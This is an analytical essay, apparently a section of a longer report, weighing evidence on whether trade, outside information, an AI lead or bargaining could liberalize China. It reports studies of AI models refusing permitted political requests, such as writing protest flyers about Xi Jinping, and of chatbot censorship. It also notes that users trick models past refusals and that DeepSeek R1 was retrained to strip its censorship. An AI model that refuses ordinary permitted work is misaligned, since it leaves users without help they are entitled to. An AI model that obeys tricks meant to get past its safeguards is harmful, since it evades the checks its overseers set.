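The failure of engagement is some evidence for exclusion, but less than exclusion's supporters think. Someone in 2000 might have thought three possibilities equally likely: that contact can liberalize China, that pressure can, or that outsiders can do very little. They might also have given China a 70 percent chance of liberalizing by now under engagement if contact was the answer, and a 5 percent chance in the other two cases. After engagement's failure, the chance that contact is the answer drops from 33 to 14 percent. The chance that pressure is the answer rises to 43 percent, but so does the chance that outsiders can do very little. The failure therefore strengthens the case for exclusion over engagement, but not over doing nothing.

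The United States has also tried shutting China out, with a trade embargo from 1950 to 1971, but this did not make Mao Zedong's government any more liberal. That period included the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the worst years of the Cultural Revolution, though the embargo caused neither. Vietnam's Communist Party has kept its monopoly of power under both embargo and trade. The United States embargoed the whole country from 1975 to 1994, then became one of its biggest customers. Supporters of exclusion can answer that Mao's successors may need economic growth to stay in power, which Mao did not.

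Exclusion might also undo something engagement achieved. Johnston cites surveys in which Chinese people with more exposure to the outside world, such as employees of joint ventures, tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic. They have not changed the government, but they are the most likely to support reform if a future leader attempts it. Johnston thinks that a China kept out of world markets from the 1990s on could have been just as repressive, more heavily armed, and more willing to help North Korea and Iran get nuclear weapons. Nobody can test this, but it is at least as plausible as the idea that an isolated China would have become a democracy.

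In a reply to Campbell and Ratner in the German Marshall Fund's *Did America Get China Wrong?*, the Chinese scholar Wang Jisi wrote that Americans have often thought they could alter other countries to their liking. His examples include South Vietnam before 1975, so he was not thinking only of trade. The best way to test his claim would be to compare similar autocracies over several decades, including some that outside powers traded with and some that they shut out. If the excluded ones opened their politics more often, without a war or a coup, that would be evidence that engagement failed because it was too soft.

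## Does outside information loosen closed societies?

Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. He assumed that people who could reach uncensored information would want it and act on it. Amodei's idea of an AI dissident in every pocket and Corr's plan to defeat the censors rest on the same assumption. If it is wrong, this route to a freer China fails no matter how long the democracies keep their lead. Advocates of coexistence can accept that information changes people's minds, provided it seldom leads to a change of government.

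### Free access for students in Beijing

The best test of the assumption is an experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing in November 2015 and set aside 331 who already had tools for getting around the Great Firewall. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest a free 18-month subscription to a fast tool that normally cost $25 a month.

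Access alone had almost no effect. Only 53 percent of the students who got the subscription without further encouragement activated it, despite six reminders, while 86 percent of the students who won a free account on a Chinese video site activated it within a week. Fewer than 5 percent of those who actively used the tool for bypassing censorship regularly read foreign news.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. They first sent newsletters about blocked news sites for two months, with no effect. For the next two months they offered $2.50 for a correct answer to each of four quizzes. The answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students with access then read the site for 5.6 minutes a week, up from nearly zero. In the 14 months after the payments ended, these students still spent 4.4 minutes a week more on the site than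 students who had received only access. When the free subscription ended, about 23 percent of them paid to keep it.

Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* found that reading uncensored information changed students' views. Their trust in the government was 21 percent lower than that of students without exposure, and they were more pessimistic about the economy and more willing to act for political change. They were also 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, and any critics who emigrate would leave fewer at home.

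Fear of the authorities doesn't seem to explain why so few students looked for foreign news on their own. When Chen and Yang asked them directly, 69 percent said they did not completely trust the central government, and a method that hid individual answers gave nearly the same figure. The students apparently underestimated the value of foreign news until they were paid to look at it.

News also spread slowly. If a student read about a sensitive event on a foreign site, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. If each student has three roommates, and people who hear the news secondhand pass it on at the same rate, each informed student informs 0.38 others on average. The news then reaches about 1.6 people, including the first reader, before it stops spreading. With eight contacts that close, each student would inform slightly more than one other, and the news could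 keep spreading. Chen and Yang's simulation has a similar tipping point. Censorship still worked when many more students got access, but it failed to keep the student body uninformed when all of them got both access and encouragement.

### West German television

For decades, people in most of East Germany could watch uncensored foreign television in their own language. The signal barely reached the Dresden district because of its terrain and distance from the transmitters. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference in reception to measure how the broadcasts affected support for the regime.

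The data came from a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, taken less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. In the Dresden district, 64 percent never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. Outside the district, 65 percent watched it every day.

Comparing viewers with nonviewers would be misleading, because people who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. In its simplest form, their estimate is

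effect of watching = (difference in support between places) / (difference in the share of viewers).

If support was 0.13 points higher outside Dresden, for example, and the share of viewers was 66 percentage points higher, watching raised support by 0.13/0.66, or about 0.2 points. The method works only if Dresden was otherwise like the other districts. Its living conditions were similar, and so were its votes in 1946, before television. East Germans moved between counties only about once in a lifetime on average, so few can have moved to get a better signal.

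West German television made East Germans more supportive of their communist government. After adjusting for age, sex and family background, Kern and Hainmueller found increases of about 0.2 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, on questions such as whether respondents felt closely attached to East Germany. The likely reason is that people watched for fun, which made a dull and repressive country easier to live in. Viewers were much more satisfied with how they could spend their free time. The archives show that the East German leadership knew about this effect.

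The East German regime fell anyway, and many scholars have credited West German television with spreading the protests of 1989. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) describes how Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern tested this idea. They used police and secret police records to map 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990, and found no effect of access to West German television on where people protested. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) summarizes an earlier article in which Kern reached the same conclusion.

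These comparisons between counties would miss any effect that television had on the whole country. Such an effect could have occurred if viewers in Leipzig phoned their cousins in Dresden, or if the broadcasts frightened the leadership in Berlin. Television may therefore still have mattered in 1989, but the evidence counts heavily against the idea that exposure to a freer and richer society steadily turns people against their rulers.

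### Mobile internet and trust in government

Uncensored information seems to damage governments more when it is about them. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps showing when each region got 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could easily browse the web and share video. They compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times between 2008 and 2017.

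In the average region, 39 percent of the population gained access to mobile broadband over the decade, and confidence in the national government fell by 2.5 percentage points from an average of 51 percent. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) compares this to the effect of a 2.2-point rise in unemployment. Older mobile networks, which carried calls and texts but little video, had no such effect. In the least corrupt countries, approval of the government rose, probably because people learned how much worse other governments were.

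Confidence in government fell only where the internet was uncensored, even though 3G also brought more people online in censoring countries. It fell further than average where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television. This is encouraging for people who hope to break the Great Firewall, since China has the controlled press and the corruption that made 3G most damaging to governments elsewhere. But governments that censor the internet differ in many ways from those that don't, so the estimate for one group may not apply to the other.

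Losing confidence in a government also doesn't necessarily lead to its liberalization. Guriev and colleagues found that in European democracies, where voters could act on their disappointment, populist parties gained but other opposition parties did not. They also cite research finding that the spread of the Russian social network VK made protests more likely but also increased support for the regime.

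### Radio, smuggled dramas and the people who left

Western radio in the Soviet bloc has the best reputation of any foreign medium for loosening closed societies, but the evidence for its effect is among the weakest. Voice of America, Radio Free Europe, Radio Liberty, the BBC and Deutsche Welle reported on strikes, dissidents and wars that communist media ignored. Interviews with Soviet travelers suggested that around a quarter of Soviet adults listened in a typical week during the 1980s. The Soviet government spent heavily on jamming the stations until 1988, so it evidently took them seriously.

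Researchers could not run surveys inside the Soviet Union, so Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty interviewed people visiting the West. Listeners had more critical opinions than nonlisteners. But as Kern and Hainmueller point out, people who tuned in to Radio Liberty almost certainly had different politics before they heard it. In their East German data, correcting for this self-selection changed the estimated effect on support for the regime from about zero to positive. Nobody has made a similar correction for Western radio in the Soviet Union.

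Much of what outsiders know about foreign media in North Korea comes from refugees, many of whom had watched smuggled South Korean dramas before they left. If 20 percent of North Koreans watched such dramas, and viewers were three times as likely as others to escape, viewers would make up 43 percent of refugees (0.6/1.4). A survey of refugees would then put the audience at more than twice its true size. Refugees also come disproportionately from the provinces along the Chinese border, where smuggled goods are easiest to get. Even a perfect estimate of the audience wouldn't show whether the dramas made people want to leave or whether people who already wanted to leave sought out the dramas.

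The North Korean government clearly worries about South Korean dramas. A law of December 2020 allows the death penalty for distributing large amounts of South Korean film and music. But after more than two decades of smuggled discs and memory sticks, the regime has become harsher about foreign culture, and no organized opposition has appeared.

### Inconvenience, distraction and sudden bans

In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts told Farrell that porous censorship works so well because governments rely on "friction" and "flooding" as well as fear. Friction makes information slightly harder to get, for example by slowing a website down or moving it lower in search results. Flooding buries it under other posts. Internet users are impatient, so small obstacles divert most of them, and they may never notice the censorship. The Chinese government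 can tolerate a determined minority using tools to get around the firewall, and foreign companies need those tools anyway.

A sudden, visible ban can backfire. China blocked Instagram on September 29, 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. About half of the mainland users whose posts showed their location kept posting, which meant they had bypassed the firewall. One app for doing this rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. People who bypassed the firewall to use Instagram also found Twitter and the blocked pages of Chinese Wikipedia, including pages about the Tiananmen massacre. Most of the new Twitter users followed entertainers and athletes at first, but within days they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as existing users were.

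Entertainment thus had opposite effects in East Germany and China. It kept East Germans content because they could get it without effort. Chinese Instagram users had to learn to evade censorship to keep using the service, and the tools they used also gave them access to political news. A government that wants to avoid the Chinese result should block foreign services before people depend on them and offer good domestic ones. China has mostly done this with AI. It began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, three months after the service launched.

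### Fewer broadcasters, more satellites

The US government has been cutting back the outside information it supplies to closed societies. In March 2025, President Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that funds Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Voice of America put nearly all of its staff on leave, and Radio Free Asia, which reported in Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur, suspended its news operations at the end of October 2025. The agency also tried to end its grant to the Open Technology Fund, which pays for tools that get around censorship. Courts blocked some of the cuts, and Voice of America was still publishing in November 2026.

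AI can't fully replace what these organizations did. A chatbot can translate and explain a report about Xinjiang, but somebody has to find the witnesses first.

Satellite internet offers something new because it bypasses the cables and exchanges that a government controls. Iran cut almost the whole country off from the internet in January 2026 while crushing the protests. Smugglers had already brought in tens of thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, and some users got videos of the killings out. The authorities jammed the signal and hunted for the dishes. Even 50,000 terminals serving ten people each would reach only half a million of Iran's roughly 90 million people. The protesters also did not need outside information to hate the government, and better information did not protect them from gunfire.

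### Political censorship in AI models

China has extended its censorship to chatbots. Rules issued in 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before they launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36 percent. The highest rate for a model from outside China was 2.8 percent. Some Chinese answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for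 his work on nuclear weapons. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability does not explain it.

The restrictions follow a political pattern. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with identical requests set in China, in a foreign country or in an invented place. Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China. Their responses also depended more on whether a request would help people organize than on whether it criticized the government, and they resisted helping even with peaceful rallies in its favor. China's censors have long treated social media similarly, because coordination is more dangerous to a regime than criticism. A Chinese assistant is therefore least helpful with organizing, the task for which Amodei wants an AI dissident.

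Users can often get around the refusals. Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to trick. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone with the skill can retrain them. In early 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove its political censorship. Somebody could copy such a model onto a laptop and carry it into China, where it would run offline, so censors couldn't block it by cutting a connection. Since the model could be Chinese, this method hardly depends on an American lead.

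American models were trained partly on Chinese state media, which biases their answers in Chinese. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. These are older models, but Messing, a co-author of the study, later found that newer ones reproduce phrases from state media at higher rates.

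Osmonbekov also describes a test by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten models from six companies for political criticism of various governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent about freer ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested protest flyers about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused nothing, so companies can avoid these refusals. But a lead in capability does not by itself ensure that a model will answer Chinese citizens freely.

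### Can AI create the demand?

Conversation with AI changes political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to half, while tailoring its arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on behavior, measured by whether people agreed to sign a petition afterward.

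Participants in experiments like these have already agreed to talk about politics with the AI, so the experiments don't address Chen and Yang's hardest problem, which was getting people to engage with outside information at all. In this respect, the participants resemble the students who took the paid quizzes. Signing a petition in a democracy is also much safer than signing one in China.

AI could still help with demand in a way that a news site can't. People open a chatbot to fix code, write a cover letter or ask about a rash, and they can ask it a political question in the same conversation if one comes up. A student who would never visit the *New York Times* might ask why a relative's village lost its land. That would make an uncensored assistant more like Instagram in 2014 than like the free subscriptions of 2015. But it would have to be clearly better than domestic assistants at everyday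 tasks, since few people will evade the firewall for a small improvement. With Chinese models about three months behind, most users would have little reason to switch. A lead of several years could change that, which is the best argument that the size of the lead matters here.

An assistant that raised politics uninvited would do more to create demand, but users might soon recognize it as foreign propaganda, and the Party could easily present it that way.

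Rulers can use all of these tools too, and they have the advantage that their software is already on people's phones. A state-approved assistant can make information harder to find by giving vague answers, and its users may never learn that better ones exist. AI can flood a discussion with thousands of plausible posts at almost no cost. It can also argue at length with one doubter at a time, and a government willing to lie can use the most persuasive methods, which are less accurate. The police may also be able to read what dissidents tell a domestic chatbot.

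AI therefore weakens the obstacle these studies found but doesn't remove it. It makes outside information easier to get and understand, and it might bring politics to people who weren't looking for it. But it does the same for the government's version, which most Chinese users will see first.

Repeating the Beijing experiment with an AI assistant could settle part of this question. Researchers would give a random group of Chinese users an uncensored assistant that is better than the local ones at everyday work, without paying anyone to discuss politics. After a year or two, they would check whether the users' beliefs had changed and whether the changes had spread to their friends. The experiment would not show whether such changes can influence a government. The best evidence for that would be a case in which an autocracy whose leaders were not already divided lost control of information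 and then made concessions.

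## Would falling behind in AI weaken the Chinese Communist Party?

The strategy of exhaustion works only if having worse AI than America weakens the Party at home. Citizens might stop supporting it, or officials might stop believing in it. If neither happens, Pottinger and Gallagher's approach would leave China weaker but under the same rulers. Campbell and Sullivan's case for coexistence does not depend on whether this happens, because they would deal with the Party whether or not Chinese people support it.

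### What keeps the Party in power

Part of the Party's support comes from performance legitimacy, meaning that people accept a government because it delivers results such as growth and order. Part also comes from nationalism. The Party teaches that it ended a "century of humiliation" by foreign powers, so national strength is part of its claim to rule. An essay in American Affairs notes that scholars have also credited power sharing among leaders and a tradition of meritocracy, but the essay focuses on mass support.

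The Party also relies on organization and force. It has branches in villages, universities and companies, and the army answers to the Party rather than to the state. The police prevent independent unions, churches and parties from becoming centers of opposition. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue that regimes born in violent revolutions last unusually long because the struggle produces a cohesive elite and a loyal army.

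Trailing in AI would mainly threaten the Party's record of results and its nationalist credentials, and would do little to weaken its branches or its ability to use force at home. In 1989, when much of Beijing had turned against the Party, the army kept it in power.

### How much support is there to lose?

Cunningham, Saich and Turiel (2020), in *Understanding CCP Resilience*, reported on eight rounds of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people. Between 2003 and 2016, satisfaction with the central government rose from 86 to 93 percent, and satisfaction with township governments, the lowest level, rose from 44 to 70 percent. Satisfaction grew fastest among poorer people and in inland regions, after the government had greatly expanded health insurance and pensions there. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that opinions follow changes in people's material lives, so support could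 fall if growth slowed. Their figures already contained a hint of this, as the share who were "very satisfied" with the central government dropped from 45 percent in 2009 to 32 percent in 2016.

Interviewees may also have given the answers they thought the government wanted. In China Leadership Monitor, Rory Truex raises the concern that some Chinese people treat a survey as a test with right and wrong answers.

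The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments, which hide individual answers, to deal with this problem. In two online surveys in 2020, each of about 2,000 people, they showed one random group three harmless statements and asked how many they agreed with, but not which ones. A second group saw the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". If the first group agreed with 1.5 statements on average and the second with 2.2, the difference would mean that about 70 percent of people supported Xi.

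In the first survey, 94 percent of respondents supported Xi when asked directly, compared with 65 to 70 percent under the list method. Between 85 and 89 percent agreed directly that China's system of government is best, but the list method put agreement at just over 50 percent. Among people who said they would not protest, only 8 percent gave fear as the reason when asked directly, but the lists suggested that fear kept nearly 40 percent of all respondents from protesting. The list method may still overstate support, since people who suspect online surveillance might not trust it either. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) also found exaggerated answers, but confirmed that a majority trusts the central government.

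The Party therefore probably has the support of a majority, though a much smaller one than its propaganda claims. It already governs several hundred million adults who do not support it. If an American lead in AI reduced its support from 65 to 55 percent, the new opponents would face the same fear and the same difficulty finding one another as the old ones. Education would not necessarily reduce support either, since college graduates, who are probably the most likely to follow the AI race, were more supportive of the Party in the list experiments than people with little schooling.

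### How trailing could hurt

Falling behind in AI could slow China's economy, but people tend to judge their economy by their own past. Martin Whyte, who has helped run surveys on inequality in China since 2004, regularly asked families how they were doing compared with five years before, and very large majorities used to say they were better off. Ren Mu of Texas A&M University explains in WAMC's *Perceptions of making it big have waned in China, survey shows* (2024) that people hardly cared about inequality as long as they believed they could get ahead.

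If trailing in AI cut the growth of household income from 4 percent a year to 3, a family's income would rise 34 percent over ten years instead of 48 percent. It would end up about 9 percent lower than it could have been, but the family would never see the income it missed. If AI speeds up growth everywhere, China might grow faster than it does now even if it is two years behind, and the Party could take the credit.

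Chinese optimism has already weakened for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Getting Ahead in Today's China* compares three national surveys from 2023 with surveys from 2004, 2009 and 2014. By 2023, people were much more critical of inequality and more likely to blame poverty on unequal opportunity. Still, in 2025, 43 percent of respondents expected to be better off in a year and only 8 percent expected to be worse off, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy*.

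China's slowdown is the closest thing to a test of the growth argument. People became more pessimistic about getting ahead, but the Party's control did not visibly weaken. A supporter of pressure could answer that discontent builds up unseen until a crisis. The list experiments make that believable, but they are no reason to expect a crisis soon.

Military weakness would alarm China's generals long before the public noticed it, because so much military information is secret. Losing a war would reveal the weakness to the public, though defeat might not end the party's rule. Argentina's military rulers gave up power after losing the Falklands War in 1982, but Saddam Hussein lost a much bigger war in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years. Supporters of a lasting AI lead say they want to avoid such a war.

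Officials could also lose confidence in the system, as part of the Soviet elite did in the 1980s. Xi has told the Party that the West is in decline. According to China Leadership Monitor, the most authoritative statement of this view is a speech he gave in 2023, which the Party's leading theoretical journal published in January 2025. His claim would become embarrassing if American AI kept transforming medicine and industry while Chinese AI did not.

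However, an official can stop believing in Western decline and still believe in one-party rule. Many Soviet reformers blamed their country's backwardness on its own system, but a Chinese official can blame foreign chip controls for China's lag in AI, and would be partly right. The controls meant to preserve the American lead therefore also give the Party an excuse for being behind. The Party would find it much harder to explain away American labs staying years ahead if China could buy all the chips it wanted, but the lead would probably be smaller in that case.

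### Pride in DeepSeek, anger at Washington

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, became a source of national pride in China even though it was only roughly as good as a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. The chip controls made the achievement look greater. Feng Ji, who heads the studio behind the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, wrote that R1 might be an achievement big enough to affect the nation's destiny. Xi included DeepSeek's founder in a meeting with leading entrepreneurs in February, and local governments and hospitals hurried to install the company's models.

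Most Chinese people probably judge AI by the products they use. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Online panels in China lean toward educated city dwellers, so the figure for the whole population may be lower. Being second in AI also might not humiliate everyone. Michigan Public (2025) describes a poll in which Chinese opinion was split on what role Beijing should play in the world.

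The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* has the most direct evidence on technology denial, from a survey of 2,506 adults that ended on January 1, 2026. Asked how China should respond to continued American restrictions on chips, 40 percent chose limiting exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons need. Another 35 percent chose investing more in Chinese chips, 21 percent getting around the restrictions through other countries, and 4 percent negotiating. In a trade war, 62 percent wanted China to retaliate even if that hurt its own economy.

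These were direct questions, so some respondents may have given patriotic answers because they were safe. The Carter Center also doesn't report asking whether Beijing shares the blame for the restrictions. But experiments that compare randomly assigned groups support the same conclusion, and the pressure to sound patriotic should affect both groups about equally.

For *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2022), Steinberg and Tan ran three such experiments in China between 2019 and 2021. Reminding people of American trade barriers made them less supportive of free trade, including with countries other than the United States. Two further experiments on high-tech policy had similar results. For *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (2025), Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded internet users of the AI race or of American sanctions on Chinese technology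 companies. The reminders made people, especially men and college graduates, more willing to give private companies their personal data. Lee and colleagues think nationalism is the likely reason.

None of these experiments measured support for the Party, so while they are good evidence that foreign pressure makes Chinese people less open to cooperating with foreigners, they are weaker evidence that it makes them more loyal. Gueorguiev found in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that hawkish views of the United States had more to do with conditions inside China than with outside pressure. If so, the Party can't count on every new chip restriction to rally the public. Still, a strategy of exhaustion depends on people turning against Beijing, and there is little sign of that so far.

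### Facial recognition and protest

AI can also help the Party stay in power, even if that AI isn't the best in the world. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied police purchases of facial-recognition software in Chinese prefectures, the districts below the provinces. They matched the contracts with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. When unrest increased in a prefecture, its police bought more of the software the next quarter.

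It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes people more or less likely to protest and which the police can't control. They checked whether weather that usually favors unrest had less effect where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, they found

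effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police AI),

where police AI is the number of standard deviations above the average. The effect is 0.92 in an average prefecture and 0.69, a quarter less, in one that is a standard deviation above it. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI that other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had bought, which suggests that the result is not simply due to some local governments being more modern.

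The statistical evidence for the one-quarter reduction is fairly weak in some versions of the estimate. Unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random, so police forces that bought more may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China's stability does not depend mainly on AI.

The purchases helped the AI industry too. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent. Some of these were for commercial customers.

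All of this happened before the chip controls of October 2022, using technology that China already has. Newer language models could let the police read messages as well as recognize faces, and models a few months or even years behind the best would be good enough for much of this.

### What the Party's AI might miss

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could mislead autocrats. Local officials distort figures that affect their careers, and a system that learns from those figures will repeat the distortions. In a democracy, journalists and political opponents might expose the mistakes, but fewer people can safely do so in an autocracy. Farrell and colleagues worry that AI could give rulers a false impression of consensus and hide divisions until it is too late to deal with them.

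Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, admits that these were "plausibility claims", but he describes a test of a similar idea by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang used 10 million posts from the social network Weibo and a real censorship model from a Chinese company. People who censor themselves leave few examples of what they would say in a crisis, so the model had trouble recognizing dangerous posts. Training it on more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people had spoken more freely, improved it a great deal. Uncensored speech abroad can therefore help China's censors.

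Better data would not remove every difficulty. University of Georgia's *The “Calibration Dilemma”* describes research by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, who argue that AI forces autocrats into risky trade-offs. For example, if 100,000 of China's roughly one billion adults were planning serious resistance, a system that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag 90,000 plotters and about 10 million other people. Arresting everyone flagged would create new enemies, but making the system less sensitive would let more plotters escape detection.

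The evidence from facial recognition is consistent with this, because Beraja and colleagues studied small local incidents of a kind the police had seen many times, while Farrell and colleagues are concerned with a rare national crisis. AI may help the Party handle local incidents without making it any better prepared for a national crisis. But this weakness comes from censorship and fear, so China would have it even with the world's best AI. It therefore adds little to the case for an American lead.

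### How large and how visible a gap would matter

Chinese people sometimes compare their lives with those of foreigners. In November 2022, after almost three years of strict Covid controls, Chinese viewers of the World Cup saw crowds without masks in Qatar. Many complained online, and state television began cutting away from the fans. Days later, protests broke out in several cities after an apartment fire in Xinjiang killed people, and many blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths. The government dropped most of the controls in December. The fire probably mattered much more than the World Cup, but the comparison hurt because the government was withholding something people missed every day.

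Chinese families could feel an AI gap personally if, for example, American AI produced a treatment that prevented one in ten cancer deaths. About 2.6 million people in China die of cancer each year, so a two-year delay would mean roughly half a million more deaths. But if American companies sold the treatment in China, there would be no gap, and if the US government stopped them, the Party could truthfully blame the US. The gap would damage the Party most if the treatment were available to China but the Chinese government kept it out or failed to provide it.

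A three-month gap in AI is too small to matter politically. A gap of two or three years would worry generals and officials, who might respond with more spending instead of reform. The Party would probably lose much public support only if the gap kept growing until people abroad were clearly healthier or getting richer much faster, and if the Chinese public blamed Beijing. This is a guess, since no modern Chinese government has faced such a gap while its own living standards were rising.

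A list experiment could test whether denying China technology protects the Party from blame for falling behind. Researchers would tell Chinese participants about an American AI advance that Chinese labs cannot match, mention the chip controls to a random half of them, and then measure private support for the Party. If support fell only among people who had not heard about the controls, that would be strong evidence that it does.

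## Can access to technology be traded for political reform?

The bargain in the entente strategy works only if an autocracy will accept its terms. If China's rulers would refuse any offer that threatened their hold on power, the coalition might still use access to technology to get better conduct abroad, but not a freer China. Anyone hoping for a freer China would have to rely on exhaustion, information or subversion. Advocates of coexistence need only a deal on conduct abroad. Western governments have offered trade, recognition or membership in return for political change several times since the 1970s, and the results follow a fairly regular pattern.

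### When rulers take a deal

Rulers have reason to comply with a demand when

p × R > C,

where R is what the reward is worth to them, p is the chance that they will actually get it, and C is what compliance costs them. Suppose a government values a trade deal at 10 and sees an 80 percent chance that the other side will deliver. The offer is then worth 8. If the demand is to let some dissidents emigrate, which costs the rulers 3, they should accept.

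Now suppose the demand is for free elections, which the rulers think they have an even chance of losing. If they value staying in power at 100, their expected loss from complying is 50. With the same 80 percent chance of delivery, the reward would have to be worth more than 62.5, over six times as much as before. It would also have to be worth that much to the rulers themselves, and faster national growth would mean little to a leader who expects to be imprisoned after losing power.

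The rulers will also consider whether they would get the reward if they refused. If they think there is a 60 percent chance of that, complying raises their chances by only 20 points, so the offer is worth 2 and even the emigration deal fails. A bargain therefore needs both a believable promise to deliver the reward and a believable threat to withhold it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, point out that a powerful state that hardly needs the deal can easily threaten to walk away, but its promise to deliver is harder to believe for the same reason.

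### Trade for exit visas

In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants a very large tax, which fell mostly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel. That October it signed a trade agreement with the Nixon administration that promised Soviet goods most-favored-nation status, meaning the ordinary tariffs that applied to most countries. Congress still had to approve the tariff change. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny this status, along with government credits, to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Jackson–Vanik amendment became law in January 1975 and allowed the president to waive the ban a year at a time.

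Before the threat became law, it led Moscow to stop collecting the tax. The Congressional Research Service (2000) dates this to late 1972, while Freedman's *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1982) dates it to March 1973. In October 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reached an informal deal with Jackson, who announced that he expected at least 60,000 exit visas a year.

Congress then reduced the reward by limiting new government credits for the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years, when Moscow had hoped for as much as $40 billion. *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1974) records that the Soviet ambassador told Kissinger that December that $75 million a year was "next to nothing" for two such large countries. He also called the legislation an attempt to interfere in Soviet internal affairs. In January 1975 Moscow repudiated the trade agreement.

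More than 100 Soviet Jews signed a letter blaming the repudiation of the trade pact on the credit limit rather than the Jackson–Vanik amendment, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due*. Freedman agrees with them. Dobrynin complained about both in the same conversation, so their effects are hard to separate. But the Soviet government had already given up its tax and tolerated the informal deal, so it was evidently willing to make some concessions for a large enough reward.

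The American side was also divided. Congress had demanded that the Soviet Union allow more emigration. Days after the repudiation, however, Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised Moscow over lunch at the Soviet embassy not to increase emigration for the moment, because that would encourage the opponents of détente in Congress (Dobrynin's journal for January 1975).

The figures below show how many Jews left the Soviet Union each year, rounded to the nearest hundred. They come mainly from two Jewish Telegraphic Agency reports, *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* and *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 As More Go to Israel*.

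| Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 32,000 | 1978 | 28,900 | 1984 | 900 |
| 1973 | 34,800 | 1979 | 51,300 | 1985 | 1,100 |
| 1974 | 20,200 | 1980 | 21,500 | 1986 | 900 |
| 1975 | 13,200 | 1981 | 9,400 | 1987 | 8,200 |
| 1976 | 14,300 | 1982 | 2,700 | 1988 | 19,000 |
| 1977 | 16,700 | 1983 | 1,300 | 1989 | 71,200 |

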